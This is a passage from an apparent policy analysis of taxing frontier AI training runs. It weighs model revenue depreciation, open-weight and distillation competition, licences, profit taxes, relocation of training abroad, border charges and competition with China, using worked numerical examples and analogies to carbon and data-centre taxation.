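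The example assumes that earnings stay level and then stop. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured how earnings change over time in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, using weekly sales on OpenRouter between 2024 and 2026. After the first few weeks, the median frontier model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, and after a year it has about 4 per cent of that share left.

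They also calculate what a model earns over its life, as a multiple of its annualized revenue one month after launch. The multiple is 0.40 if the market doesn't grow, 0.53 if it grows 2.7-fold a year and 0.65 if it grows 4.5-fold. The last two growth rates are close to the recent revenue growth of OpenAI and Anthropic.

By those multiples, a model that starts with a margin of $200 million a month would earn $960 million over its lifetime in a market with no growth, $1.27 billion with growth like OpenAI's, and $1.56 billion with growth like Anthropic's. With no growth, the $1 billion run would fall just short of recovering its cost, even untaxed. With growth like OpenAI's, it would recover its cost only without the tax, and with growth like Anthropic's, it would barely cover both its cost and the tax.

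This probably understates the return, because OpenRouter's customers switch models more easily than most, and a developer keeps data, methods and experience for its next model. Zhang and colleagues find that a developer's lead in capability shrinks by about 40 to 50 per cent a year, far more slowly than any one model's share of revenue. A training run that loses money on its own can still be worth doing if it improves the next one.

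### Training a smaller model instead

A taxed developer can also shrink the run. A simple model by jessicata (2024), in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, helps to separate the two effects. Spending x on training produces a model worth f(x) a day to each customer. If customers can get an open model worth f(y) for nothing, a closed developer can charge only for the difference. With a training tax at rate t added,

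profit = customers × days × [f(x) − f(y)] − (1 + t) × x

The tax affects both whether a training run is worth doing and what size is most profitable. The open model affects only whether the run is worth doing, because it lowers profit by the same amount whatever the developer spends.

Suppose earnings rise with the square root of training spending, as in the earlier choice model, and that a $1 billion run would earn $2 billion without open competition. A 50 per cent tax again cuts compute by 56 per cent, and profit falls from $1 billion to $667 million. If open models take away less than $667 million of the earnings, the developer still trains the smaller model. If they take away between $667 million and $1 billion, the tax stops the run. Competition from open models can therefore lead a developer to cancel a run that the tax alone would only have shrunk, because it removes the profit from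 the smaller run.

### Leaders pay and followers don't

A tax on training runs above a threshold applies to the leader but not to a follower that distils the leader's model with a small fraction of the compute. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, estimates that a frontier run costs about 40 times as much as using an open model to reach the previous frontier's capability. In his scenarios, the cost of a frontier run rises from $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030, while the cost of copying falls towards $5 million. The 2026 figure looks high next to Poleg's estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars, and the later figures depend on training compute growing 2.5-fold every year.

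At Matsuoka's 2026 costs, a 50 per cent tax on leaders alone would raise the ratio of leaders' costs to followers' costs from 40 to 60. He projects that the ratio will reach 3,600 or more by 2030 without any tax. The tax would therefore widen followers' advantage, but by much less than the cost trends he expects.

The wider gap matters most to a company that could either lead or follow. Suppose it could wait six months, copy the leader for $25 million and earn $10 million a month for a year, for a profit of $95 million. If it led by six months instead, it would make $200 million without the tax but lose $300 million with it, so the tax makes waiting the better choice.

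Taxing the follower as well would barely help, because at a 50 per cent rate it would owe $12.5 million and still make $82.5 million. A threshold low enough to cover the follower would also cover many companies that adapt existing models for their own use. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on all training could push such companies towards off-the-shelf models and discourage useful post-training.

### When the frontier slows, so do the copies

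If every company waits for another to lead, they soon run out of new models to copy. AI Futures Project similarly argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have weaker models to distil and fewer good algorithms to copy or steal. It estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely, because much of China's progress comes from American work.

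Those two numbers are judgements, but they allow a rough calculation. Assume that a follower progresses through both its own research and copying, and that it copies faster the further it is behind the leader. A follower that now stays six months behind, and would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped, then gets about a fifth of its progress from its own research and the rest from copying.

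| Source of the follower's progress | Lead time after the frontier slows by a third | Lead time after the frontier slows by half |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 6 months | 6 months |
| One-fifth own research, as the estimates imply | 5.2 months | 4.5 months |
| Own research only, at today's pace | None after 18 months | None after 12 months |

In the middle row, a tax that slowed the frontier by a third would make the leader lose about three weeks of its lead, worth roughly $150 million in the example, far less than the $500 million tax. The bottom row is much worse for the leader, and for anyone who wants the tax to reduce danger, because the followers would soon determine how fast the frontier advances.

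Slower progress at the frontier also benefits the developers that pay the tax. Zhang and colleagues find that newer models from rivals take about four-fifths of the revenue share that a frontier model loses in its first year, and that the model loses share faster when rivals improve faster. If a tax slowed every developer by a third, each model's share would presumably fall a third more slowly. In a market with no growth, that would raise the model's lifetime earnings by 48 per cent, almost enough to cover a 50 per cent tax.

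The break-even example exaggerates the effect of a tax that all the leading developers pay, because it treats the lead time as fixed. If they all released new models less often, each model would take longer to become obsolete, so they would probably space out their training runs rather than abandon them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that open models account for about a fifth of the pressure on a frontier model's share. If only the closed developers slowed and open models kept improving at the old pace, a frontier model's lifetime earnings would still rise by about 35 per cent. Open models probably account for more of the pressure now, since the estimate uses data up to May 2026 and they have gained customers since. A developer taxed alone would get almost none of this benefit while its rivals carried on as before.

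### If open developers leave

A government might extend the tax to open developers or require them to hold a licence. Those with little revenue might then stop training large models or stop publishing them. Open models would take longer to catch up with closed ones, and closed developers would recover part of what the tax had cost them.

In the example, a training run with a six-month lead makes a $200 million profit without the tax and loses $300 million with it. If enough open developers leave to extend the lead to eight months, the taxed run makes $100 million and goes ahead. The developer pays $500 million in tax but earns an extra $400 million from customers who have no cheap alternative for two more months. Customers therefore indirectly bear four-fifths of the tax.

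A licence could have a larger effect in the same direction, because it costs a leading developer so little. Suppose an application costs $10 million and the rules drive out enough open developers to extend the lead from six months to eight. The developer's profit then rises from $200 million to $590 million, and previously unprofitable runs become profitable. A licence intended to restrain frontier training could therefore encourage it, unless the authority also limited the number or size of runs.

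Some licence conditions would exclude open developers no matter how much money they had. ControlAI's proposal would require developers to have a plan for shutting down a system that proves too dangerous. An open developer can switch off its own service, but it can't recall parameters that people have already downloaded.

It is hard to predict how many would leave. Nvidia earns its return by selling chips, so it could treat a tax on its open models as a marketing cost. Chinese developers have public support, and an American tax might not reach them. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists state-guided investment funds and vouchers for cheaper computing as part of that support. The tax would most threaten American companies that resemble Moonshot, with models that are expensive to train, modest sales and no chip business.

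Alderson says he would pay ten times what he pays now for AI, and that the threat of customers switching to an open model stops a few large developers from charging that much. Meta and Alibaba have already withheld some models without any tax, so it would be hard to tell how many models were later withheld because of one.

### Who pays a tax on money already spent

Economists call the division of a tax between buyers and sellers its incidence. A tax on each token sold raises the cost of every sale, so sellers usually pass some of it on to buyers. But a developer pays a training tax before its first sale. It then charges whatever price earns it the most, and the tax it has already paid doesn't change that price.

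To cover the tax within a six-month lead, the developer would need a margin of $250 million a month instead of $200 million. If its margin is 60 per cent of revenue, it would have to raise prices by 15 per cent without losing any customers. It would already have done so if it could. If more than a fifth of its customers left for other models, it would earn less than it did before the price rise.

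How close the developer is to that limit depends on whether cheap models pull down the price of expensive ones. Matsuoka distinguishes two cases. In the first, contracts, compliance rules and switching costs keep premium prices steady. In the second, software sends each query to the cheapest adequate model, which keeps premium prices at a fixed multiple of the falling open-model price. The developer's margin then shrinks every month, so it has even less chance of recovering the tax. The tax can still raise prices over time, but only by preventing some training runs, which leaves customers with fewer good models.

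That suggests taxing rent instead. The table compares the 50 per cent training tax with a 50 per cent tax on the run's profit after deducting its full cost.

| Lead time | Revenue from the training tax | Revenue from the profit tax |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Nothing, no run | Nothing, no run |
| 6 months | Nothing, no run | $100 million |
| 8 months | $500 million | $300 million |
| 12 months | $500 million | $700 million |

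The profit tax never stops a training run that would otherwise have gone ahead. Thomson Reuters reports that the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, prefers taxing profits to taxing data-centre investment for a similar reason. But when open models keep lead times short, the profit tax raises little revenue. OpenAI would owe nothing now because it makes a loss. Gordon and Patel also point out that today's tax system captures windfalls poorly and that significant revenue may be years away.

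A profit tax also has to let developers deduct losses on failed runs from profits on successful ones if it is to leave their decisions to train unchanged. Suppose a training run has an even chance of a twelve-month lead, which makes $1.4 billion, or a two-month lead, which loses $600 million. On average it makes $400 million. If the government takes 60 per cent of the gain and gives no relief for the loss, the average falls to −$20 million and the developer won't start.

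Some people want a tax on profits because they think the profit motive drives the race. The rates in an early proposal ranged from 20 per cent to 80 per cent or more of AI profits, with some of the revenue going to safety research. By its calculation, about $160 million a year would pay all of the roughly 400 safety researchers then working. But a true profit tax wouldn't slow training much. Even at 80 per cent, the developer would keep $40 million from the run with a six-month lead, though investors who could put the money elsewhere might find that too little for the risk.

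To discourage training, the government would have to tax the model's margin without letting the developer deduct the cost of the training run. At a 20 per cent rate, the developer would need a lead of 6.25 months to break even, and at 80 per cent it would need 25 months. The 80 per cent rate would end commercial frontier training at today's lead times. It would also take away money that companies now spend on safety research, a drawback acknowledged in the proposal.

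### Exempting open weights

Faivre and Cen mention that a tax meant to address harm caused by the pursuit of profit could exempt open-weight models. The usual arguments for such an exemption concern research and oversight. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that outsiders can check an open model against its developer's claims, and that some safety research needs direct access to the parameters. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that safety may depend on letting more people test and strengthen models, and asks governments to avoid premature restrictions.

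These are benefits to others that the developer mostly doesn't collect, so they are a reason to lower a corrective tax, while the fact that a release can't be undone is a reason to raise it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) assumes that once the weights are published, nobody has to wait to obtain the model. People still need chips and expertise to use it, which delays some of them. Even so, a tax based on harm could well be higher for a dangerous open model than for a closed one, and lower for a weak open model that many researchers use, whereas a blanket exemption would treat both open models the same.

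Existing and proposed rules already treat open models more gently, and they define them in different ways.

| Rule | Treatment of open models |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Exempts open-source models from disclosure and documentation duties, but not if the developer makes money from them |
| American transparency bill, 2026 | Would exempt fully open-source models that pass a test set by the Federal Trade Commission |
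| American voluntary security review | Covers closed frontier models only |
| Casar's token tax | The company that deploys an open model pays, if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs |

*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes the European rule, PolicyRisk describes the transparency bill, and Forkast describes the security review, which it considers a structural advantage for open developers. The last row comes from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Casar's approach would make some users of open models pay, but it wouldn't affect the decision to train one.

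If a training tax copied the European condition, Moonshot might have to pay because it sells access to its models, while Nvidia might not because it earns its money from chips. The exemption would then favour Nvidia, the largest company involved.

Exempting any developer that eventually publishes its weights would create another loophole. A closed developer with a six-month lead could sell its model for six months, then publish the weights just as cheap rivals arrive, when it would lose little by doing so. It would keep its $200 million profit instead of losing $300 million under the tax. The exemption would cancel the tax for the runs that the tax would otherwise have stopped, and it would make more frontier models publicly available.

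Requiring publication on the day of release would close that loophole, but then few developers without another source of income would use the exemption. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes the more general problem that developers adjust both their prices and their openness in response to policy. In its economic model, even a small subsidy for using an AI model can lead the developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy and become less open. The paper doesn't study a training tax, but an exemption worth $500 million would give developers a much stronger reason to adjust.

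### Does commoditisation make a tax unnecessary?

Someone who wants less frontier training might conclude that open models will reduce it without any law. Bedor's *Arguments against open source AI are very bad* quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI in order to disagree with him. Ball says a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism", with AI a public good instead of a market product. He means this as a warning, but a supporter of slower development could welcome it.

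Gan provides the most formal support. If every developer published its research findings immediately, no developer could get ahead of the others, and each would bear the full danger its own research added. In Gan's illustration, the share of compute spent on research then falls from 50 to 0.06 per cent. The dangerous period between AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 per cent.

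Real open models fall well short of this ideal, as Gan accepts. They come out months after the closed models, developers keep much of their research private, and foreign rivals can use whatever is published. An open-weight release also contains the finished model but not necessarily the methods used to make it. Still, Gan's result shows that removing the reward for being first can slow a race a great deal, if nothing else drives it.

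jessicata also thinks open models probably reduce the incentive to race. A comment on *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* gives a counterexample. A developer that would prefer not to push the frontier can hold back while its current model makes money. Once an open rival takes those earnings away, it has to build something better to survive. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frequent releases fit this account at least as well as they fit Gan's.

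Many defenders of open models also doubt that commoditisation will reduce investment. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) points to Linux, the free operating system, which copied many functions of Windows and then became the basis for Android and much of cloud computing. Businesses kept investing because the value moved to other products. If AI follows that pattern, open models won't reduce investment, so they can't replace a training tax. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* finds that use of both open and closed models grew after DeepSeek's breakthrough in 2025 and demand for computing didn't fall.

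Zhang and colleagues offer a different reason to leave training untaxed. When a developer improves its model, it gains partly by taking rivals' customers, which encourages too much investment, but some of the benefit goes to users who don't pay for it, which leads to too little. They estimate that the first effect is about three-quarters the size of the second, so developers invest slightly less than would be best for everyone. Their estimate covers only customers and competitors, and leaves out the accidents and misuse on which the argument for a corrective tax rests.

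The opposite view is that cheap copying makes it more urgent to control training, because the original run is the last point at which control is practical. A government can find a $1 billion run and stop it. It has much less chance of stopping fifty companies that each spend a few million dollars to reproduce the result, and it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

The right tax then depends on whether the copies would exist without the original. Suppose each developer with a given capability adds a one in a million chance of a $100 trillion loss, which is $100 million of expected harm. If ten followers can reach that capability only by copying the leader, the leader's run causes $1.1 billion of expected harm. If all ten would have reached it independently at about the same time, the run causes $100 million. A 50 per cent tax on the leader's $1 billion run would be $500 million,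 which is less than half the expected harm in the first case and five times the expected harm in the second.

If commoditisation were limiting spending on training as a tax would, the cost of the largest training runs would level off while lead times stayed short and sales of AI kept growing. An earlier sign would be weak demand for new data centres. Matsuoka calculates that demand for tokens must roughly double every year for four years, and premium prices must hold up, to pay for the capacity that companies have announced. So far there is little sign of a levelling-off or of weak demand. Spending at Anthropic and OpenAI rose in the quarter when Kimi K3 came out, although the totals don't show how much of the increase went to training.

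Open models already match closed ones at hacking after six or seven months, which supports the claim that dangerous capabilities spread but doesn't show that controlling the leading companies would stop the spread. Testing that would require observing what open developers do when the leaders slow down. If the leaders went six months without a major advance and open models slowed soon afterwards, a tax on a handful of large training runs could hold back the whole field. But if open models kept improving at the same pace, the tax would mostly change which developers were ahead.

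## Whether training would move to another country

A tax that changes which developers are ahead could also change where they train. Economists call the part of a taxed activity that goes elsewhere leakage, and they measure it as a rate:

leakage rate = increase in the activity elsewhere ÷ reduction at home

Suppose an American tax cuts training in the United States by 40 units, and training in other countries rises by 10. The leakage rate is 25 per cent, and training worldwide falls by 30 units. At a leakage rate of 100 per cent, the tax would move training abroad without reducing the worldwide total.

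| What moves | Example | What the taxing country loses |
|---|---|---|
| The computation | An American developer trains in a data centre abroad | The tax, and easy inspection of the chips |
| The company | A developer moves its headquarters abroad | The tax, and much of its legal power over the developer |
| The market | A foreign rival wins customers with an untaxed model | Sales, and perhaps its technical lead |

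A training run that moves from Texas to Norway is just as dangerous and is harder for American officials to inspect. If a foreign rival takes the market, the danger depends on how careful that rival is.

Faivre and Cen say a company can shift ownership of its intellectual property and its reported profits to a low-tax country. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinationals already avoid tax by transferring digital assets to foreign affiliates. Such transfers could defeat a tax on whoever owns the model, but not a tax on operations, because the chips stay where they are.

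### Why training is easy to move

Training requires little data transfer into or out of the data center. The hypothetical run uses 20 trillion tokens, or about 80 terabytes of text, which a ten-gigabit connection can send to another continent in 18 hours. The active parameters take up about one terabyte and can be sent back in a quarter of an hour. During training, the chips exchange data almost entirely with each other, so they have to be close together but can be far from the developer and its customers.

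Serving customers involves constant traffic. A data centre 10,000 kilometres away adds about a tenth of a second to each exchange. Someone reading an answer would barely notice the delay, but a software agent that makes 500 exchanges in a row would take almost a minute longer. Privacy laws and contracts also keep some customers' data in their own country.

The site needn't be large. The 31,000 chips in the hypothetical run would draw about 43 megawatts, a small fraction of what a one-gigawatt data centre uses. A developer that already has chips in two countries may not have to build anything, because it can train on the foreign chips and serve customers from the ones at home.

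How much compute a developer would have to move abroad to avoid a tax depends on what the government taxes. By a rough estimate, Anthropic uses 6 to 7 per cent of its compute for final training runs and about two-thirds for all its research. It would therefore need to find only a few per cent of its capacity abroad to avoid a tax on final runs, but would have to move most of its capacity to avoid a tax on all research.

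The developer gains by moving if

tax saved > extra cost of computing abroad + one-off cost of the move

Suppose foreign chips cost 20 per cent more and moving costs $10 million. Training the $135 million run abroad then costs an extra $37 million. The developer would pay a 10 per cent tax of $13.5 million rather than move, but would move to avoid a 50 per cent tax of $67.5 million. Moving becomes cheaper than paying the tax at a rate of about 27 per cent. Those costs are invented, but a sudden switch is plausible. Faivre and Cen warn that a small change in a tax can cause a large response when companies face a yes-or-no choice such as whether to relocate. With only five to ten American frontier developers, one developer's move could remove a tenth of the tax base or more.

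Other things make it harder to leave. Anthropic can't cancel most of its computing contracts, so it would have to find another use for that capacity if it trained elsewhere. Foreign data centres may not have enough advanced chips to spare, and a new site needs a large power connection. Cheap foreign electricity is only a weak reason to move, because energy is a small part of the cost. Security may matter more, since anyone who copies the parameters has the whole model. A developer that trains abroad has to trust the host government as well as the owner of the data centre.

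A company can train a model abroad without moving its staff, because engineers can manage most of a training run remotely. Staff are a much bigger obstacle to moving the company itself. Export rules are an obstacle to moving the training. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips and has required export licences for some models, and it could refuse to license chips for a site that existed mainly to avoid the tax.

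### What happened with other taxes

No country seems to have taxed training itself. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) describes governments that wanted to tax AI but had mostly vague proposals, and Ramzanali's list of American options has no tax on training runs. So nobody has observed how high a training tax must be before a developer leaves, how long the move takes, or what other governments do to attract the developer. The closest evidence comes from taxes and subsidies on other things.

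*Beggar Thy Neighbor?*, a 2009 study by Wilson, examined tax credits for research in American states. Minnesota introduced the first in 1982, and 32 states had one by 2006. Wilson used data from 1981 to 2004 to examine how company research spending in each state responded to the after-tax cost of research there and in other states. He allowed for permanent differences between states, such as the education of their workers, and for changes in the national economy.

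In the long run, a state's research falls by about 2.5 per cent when its own research cost rises by 1 per cent, and grows by about as much when the cost in other states rises by 1 per cent. Wilson concludes that when a state raises its credit by one percentage point, research there grows by 3 to 4 per cent, and nearly all of this growth comes from other states.

He also says research outside the state falls by 3 to 4 per cent, which can't be right if only one small state raises its credit. If a state with 5 per cent of the country's research gained 3.5 per cent, research in the other states would have to fall by only 0.2 per cent to offset it. The 3 to 4 per cent figure makes sense as one state's loss when all the states around it raise their credits by one percentage point.

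Taken literally, Wilson's estimates also imply that raising the cost of research in every state would leave total research unchanged. That conflicts with the fall in research after the American tax change of 2022, perhaps partly because of his method. When he controls for each year separately, his estimate is so imprecise that the true response to a nationwide change could be anywhere from strongly negative to strongly positive. He gets a precise estimate close to zero only when he replaces those controls with a simple time trend and national output. His evidence that research moves between states is stronger than his evidence about the total.

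Wilson's figures on these credits probably overstate how readily a whole company would leave the country over a national training tax, because moving research from Ohio to Indiana doesn't involve visas, export licences or a foreign legal system. But they may understate how readily training alone would move, because the research he studied is done largely by people in laboratories, who are harder to move than computing. Wilson thinks multinationals may be able to move research across borders fairly easily, but he has no data on it.

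*Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2015) provides direct evidence on how taxes affect people's movement between countries. It uses patents to track inventors in eight rich countries between 1977 and 2000. Changes in the top income tax rate affect the very best inventors more than slightly less successful ones, who often earn too little to pay it. The paper compares how the two groups moved after the rate changed, to separate the effect of the tax from anything else that made a country more or less attractive that year.

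Foreign inventors were far more mobile than native ones. If a country raises its top rate from 40 to 46 per cent, inventors keep 10 per cent less of each extra dollar they earn. The estimates imply that the country would then lose about 10 per cent of the foreign inventors in the top 1 per cent, but only about 0.3 per cent of the native ones. Inventors who work for multinationals respond more to tax differences, but less to the tax in a country where their employer does much of its research.

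This suggests a developer with most of its research in one city would find it hard to take its staff elsewhere. But a training tax doesn't directly reduce anyone's salary, and a company that relocates can offer its researchers more money to move. The study doesn't cover moving the chips while the researchers stay where they are, which is the easiest way to avoid the tax.

Climate policy offers the longest record of countries charging for something their neighbours don't. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) combined 64 studies. In the economic models that predict leakage, the average rate is 27 per cent, with estimates from −8 to 90 per cent. A negative rate means that emissions elsewhere fall too, for example because cleaner technology spreads. Studies of what actually happened find almost no effect on trade in goods.

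Most of those studies cover the early years of the European scheme, when governments gave vulnerable industries free allowances, so they don't show what happens when an industry has to pay in full. The OECD has since published broader estimates in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, which covers 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. Half of the leakage rates are below about 3 per cent, but the average is 14 per cent because a few are very high, particularly in small open economies. By analogy, Britain would lose more training from a tax of its own than the United States would.

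Investment has moved more than trade. Across 25 estimates from four studies, Chen and colleagues find a clear increase in investment outside the regulated areas. The increase is larger in industries with less capital tied up in one place. Chinese companies moved investment out of the regions with pilot carbon markets even though the average carbon price there was only about $5 a tonne.

Frontier training resembles those mobile industries in some respects. Moving a model to another country costs almost nothing, and a developer has to keep buying new chips, so it can regularly reconsider where to put them, whereas a steelmaker is more tied to its existing plant. But each data centre is also a very large fixed investment, so a training tax might at first affect where companies build next, with little visible change in where they train now.

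### What data-centre tax breaks did

American states have tried to attract data centres for years, mostly by not taxing their equipment. The National Taxpayers Union, which favours this treatment, counts 38 states that exempt new data-centre equipment or have no general sales tax. The Tax Foundation compared the taxes on a $1 billion data centre in several states and found that California was the only one to charge sales tax on the equipment, at $72.6 million in the first year.

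Virginia has exempted data centres since 2010. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's auditors, says that northern Virginia has 13 per cent of the world's operating data-centre capacity, more than any other market. It attributes this to several factors. VACo's *Comprehensive JLARC Study on Data Centers Highlights Positive Impacts to Virginia Economy*, a summary by the state's association of counties, says the exemption was a significant one.

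According to the auditors' figures, reported by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the exemption saved data centres $928.6 million in the 2023 financial year, and each dollar of lost revenue brought in about 48 cents of other state revenue. The net cost to the state was therefore about $480 million. The Uptime Institute (2026), which advises the data-centre industry, reports that the exemption was worth $1.6 billion by 2025, more than double the year before.

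Moore (2026, *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks*) counted more than a dozen states in March that were cutting or rewriting their tax exemptions for data centers.

| State | Change | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Ended the exemption for electricity | July 2025 |
| Washington | Ended the exemption for replacement servers at existing sites | July 2026 |
| Virginia | Kept the equipment exemption but added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | July 2026 |

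The Minnesota Legislative Budget Office records the first change, and the Uptime Institute records the second. Virginia's tax was the first of its kind, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026). It was a compromise, because the state Senate had wanted to end the equipment exemption. According to Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax*, Governor Abigail Spanberger opposed ending it, reportedly because breaking a promise that runs until 2035 might damage the state's reputation for stability.

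We can't learn much about a training tax from the Virginia tax because it is too small. It would add about $1 million, or 0.8 per cent, to the cost of the hypothetical run. The state also refunds anything it collects above $600 million a year, so if the exemption is worth as much as it was in 2025, data centres as a group still save about $1 billion more from it than they pay in the new tax.

Ohio has limited its incentives too. Faivre and Cen describe how the state's power regulator also requires large new data centres to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85 per cent of the electricity capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it. This may keep data centres in place when taxes rise, because a company bound by such a contract has less to gain from leaving.

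Nobody seems to have measured how any of these changes affected where companies build. Most took effect only in July 2026, and a company usually chooses a site years before opening it. Moore mentions signs that much of the construction would go ahead without tax breaks. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, quoted by Thomson Reuters, also expects companies to build without subsidies, but he warns that if the United States blocks data centres, other countries will get them, "taking the jobs, tax base, and geopolitical influence". These claims are compatible because losing a subsidy is much milder than a ban. A training tax could resemble either, depending on the rate.

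A national tax would be harder to escape than Virginia's, which a company can avoid by choosing one of dozens of other states. But a developer can train abroad on a small part of its capacity without moving its other data centres, so a high tax on final training runs inside the country would probably lose much of its tax base within a few years.

### Taxing the company or the customer

The simplest remedy is to tax a developer on all its training, wherever the chips are. An American developer would then owe the same $67.5 million whether it trained in Norway or Texas, and would have no tax reason to move the run. If Norway had its own tax, the United States could subtract what the developer paid there from its American tax bill. American auditors would need records from foreign data centres, but they could require the developer to provide these as a condition of doing business.

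This leaves the developer with a reason to move its legal home out of the United States. US law already partly guards against this by taxing some companies that move as if they were still American. The rule applies if the old shareholders still own at least 80 per cent of the company and it does little business in its new country. The rule wouldn't stop investors from founding the next developer in another country, and it doesn't apply to foreign rivals.

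To reach those, a government can charge for access to its customers. Faivre and Cen note that consumption is harder to relocate than production, and that many countries already collect tax from the sellers of digital and cloud services. About 170 countries have a value-added tax, according to Bloomberg Government. The token tax works this way, but it depends on how much people use a model. A charge that depended on training could be

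charge = tax rate × cost of the training run × share of the model's sales made in the country

A developer that spent $135 million on a training run and made 40 per cent of its sales in the United States would owe $27 million at a 50 per cent rate. It would owe the same amount whether it trained in Texas, Norway or Shanghai.

The formula removes the advantage of training abroad, but developers that follow the frontier at lower cost would still owe less. If Kimi K2.5 really cost about $13 million to train, Moonshot would owe $2.6 million on the same share of sales. Moonshot could also report a lower cost, and American officials would struggle to disprove it. The developer of an open-weight model may not sell it at all, so the government would have to charge the companies that host it, and would miss customers who run it themselves.

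The formula is also better for raising revenue than for improving safety. A developer that sold only to foreigners would owe the United States nothing, although its training run might endanger Americans just as much. A government worried about harm would do better to tax its own developers on the whole run and use the formula only for foreign ones. That would put its developers at a disadvantage in other markets, and if several countries each charged for the whole run, the total could far exceed the harm.

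The European Union's carbon border charge is the main precedent. It makes importers of goods such as steel pay roughly what a European producer would have paid for the emissions. In the models reviewed by Chen and colleagues, border charges lower the leakage rate by about 8 percentage points, which leaves most of it in place. Mehling, Dolphin and Ritz, in *The European Union's CBAM*, also doubt that the charge reduces leakage much, but they find that it speeds up the spread of carbon pricing. A government whose exporters will pay anyway may prefer to collect the money itself. A charge on foreign-trained models could likewise speed up the spread of training taxes.

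Customs officers can't measure a model the way they weigh steel, because it enters the country as a file or as answers to queries. Chips are physical goods, and Ramzanali's list includes a fee on exporting them. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, a 50 per cent training tax comes to $1 per chip-hour. A chip that trained models nonstop for four years would owe about $35,000, so an export fee would have to be that high to match the tax. But many exported chips will mostly run models for customers rather than train them, and the seller can't know which. A high fee would also encourage buyers to switch to Chinese chips.

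### An agreement between a few countries

If countries charge the same tax, it gives developers no reason to move between them. Chen and colleagues find that each additional 10 per cent of world emissions covered by carbon markets lowers the predicted leakage rate by 4.7 percentage points. In one study they cite, leakage from European climate policy through lost competitiveness falls from 28 to 3 per cent if China joins. Wolf (2025), in *A CBAM for Exports*, recommends that the EU form "climate clubs" with its trading partners instead of making its border rules more complicated.

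An AI agreement would need fewer members than a climate agreement, because so few countries have frontier developers. But a single country that stayed out could do more damage, because it could take in all the world's frontier training more easily than all the world's steelmaking. If the world's developers did 20 runs a year of the hypothetical size, each lasting three months, about five would be in progress at once. Together they would need 155,000 chips and about 220 megawatts. Even if the runs were three times as large, one data centre of less than a gigawatt could host them all.

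The members would therefore have to control chips as well as their own developers. This would involve the United States and Taiwan, which dominate chip design and manufacture, and the Netherlands, where ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. They could refuse to supply a tax haven for training, but they couldn't take back the chips it already had. They would also have to agree on who keeps the tax, because the developer's home country, the country with the data centre and the countries with the customers could each claim a share. Irwin and colleagues raise the related problem that the leading AI powers might veto a tax that benefits everyone else.

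### Competition with China

The most serious objection to an American training tax is that Chinese developers wouldn't pay it. A 50 per cent tax on all training and research compute might delay American developers by roughly three to five months, and the AI Futures Project estimates that they lead China by four to eight months. The delay would be longer if slower experiments also slowed progress on algorithms. China might then be first to build systems that can break into power grids or automate AI research, and an early lead in automated research could be impossible to reverse.

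The objection also applies if the purpose of the tax is safety. A developer with a large lead can delay a release to fix a problem, but one with a rival close behind is under pressure to cut corners. The United States would give up that lead without reducing the danger, because a single Chinese training run could create the capability it feared. Leakage rates from climate policy are not reassuring here, because the harm from carbon emissions is cumulative. Preventing three-quarters of emissions brings three-quarters of the benefit, whereas preventing three out of four dangerous models may achieve very little.

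One reply is that Chinese developers would slow down too, since they copy much of what American developers discover. They also have fewer advanced chips because of export controls. Both points depend on current conditions continuing. If Chinese developers did more of their own research, they would lose less when American developers slowed down.

The objection is weaker for a smaller tax. By the earlier estimates, a 50 per cent tax on final runs alone would cut research compute by 5 to 12 per cent, delaying American developers by ten days to four weeks. That would hardly lose them a lead of several months, but it would also do little to make anyone safer, so supporters who want a tax to slow development can't answer the objection by pointing to how short a delay a small tax would cause.

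Supporters of a tax or license can question how much it would protect Americans to develop powerful AI before China does. Being first protects them if the main danger is that the Chinese government will use powerful AI against them, but much less if the danger is that developers lose control of their systems, because an American accident could be just as bad as a Chinese one.

The remaining option is to start with a low tax and raise it only if China adopts a similar one. The United States would lose little if China refused. China has set up its own carbon markets, so it isn't opposed to such charges in principle, but nobody knows whether it would accept one on AI. Each country would also have to check the other's declarations. A training run that draws 43 megawatts is easy to hide among data centres that use gigawatts, so without inspectors or reliable records from the chips, either country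 could train in secret and pay no tax.
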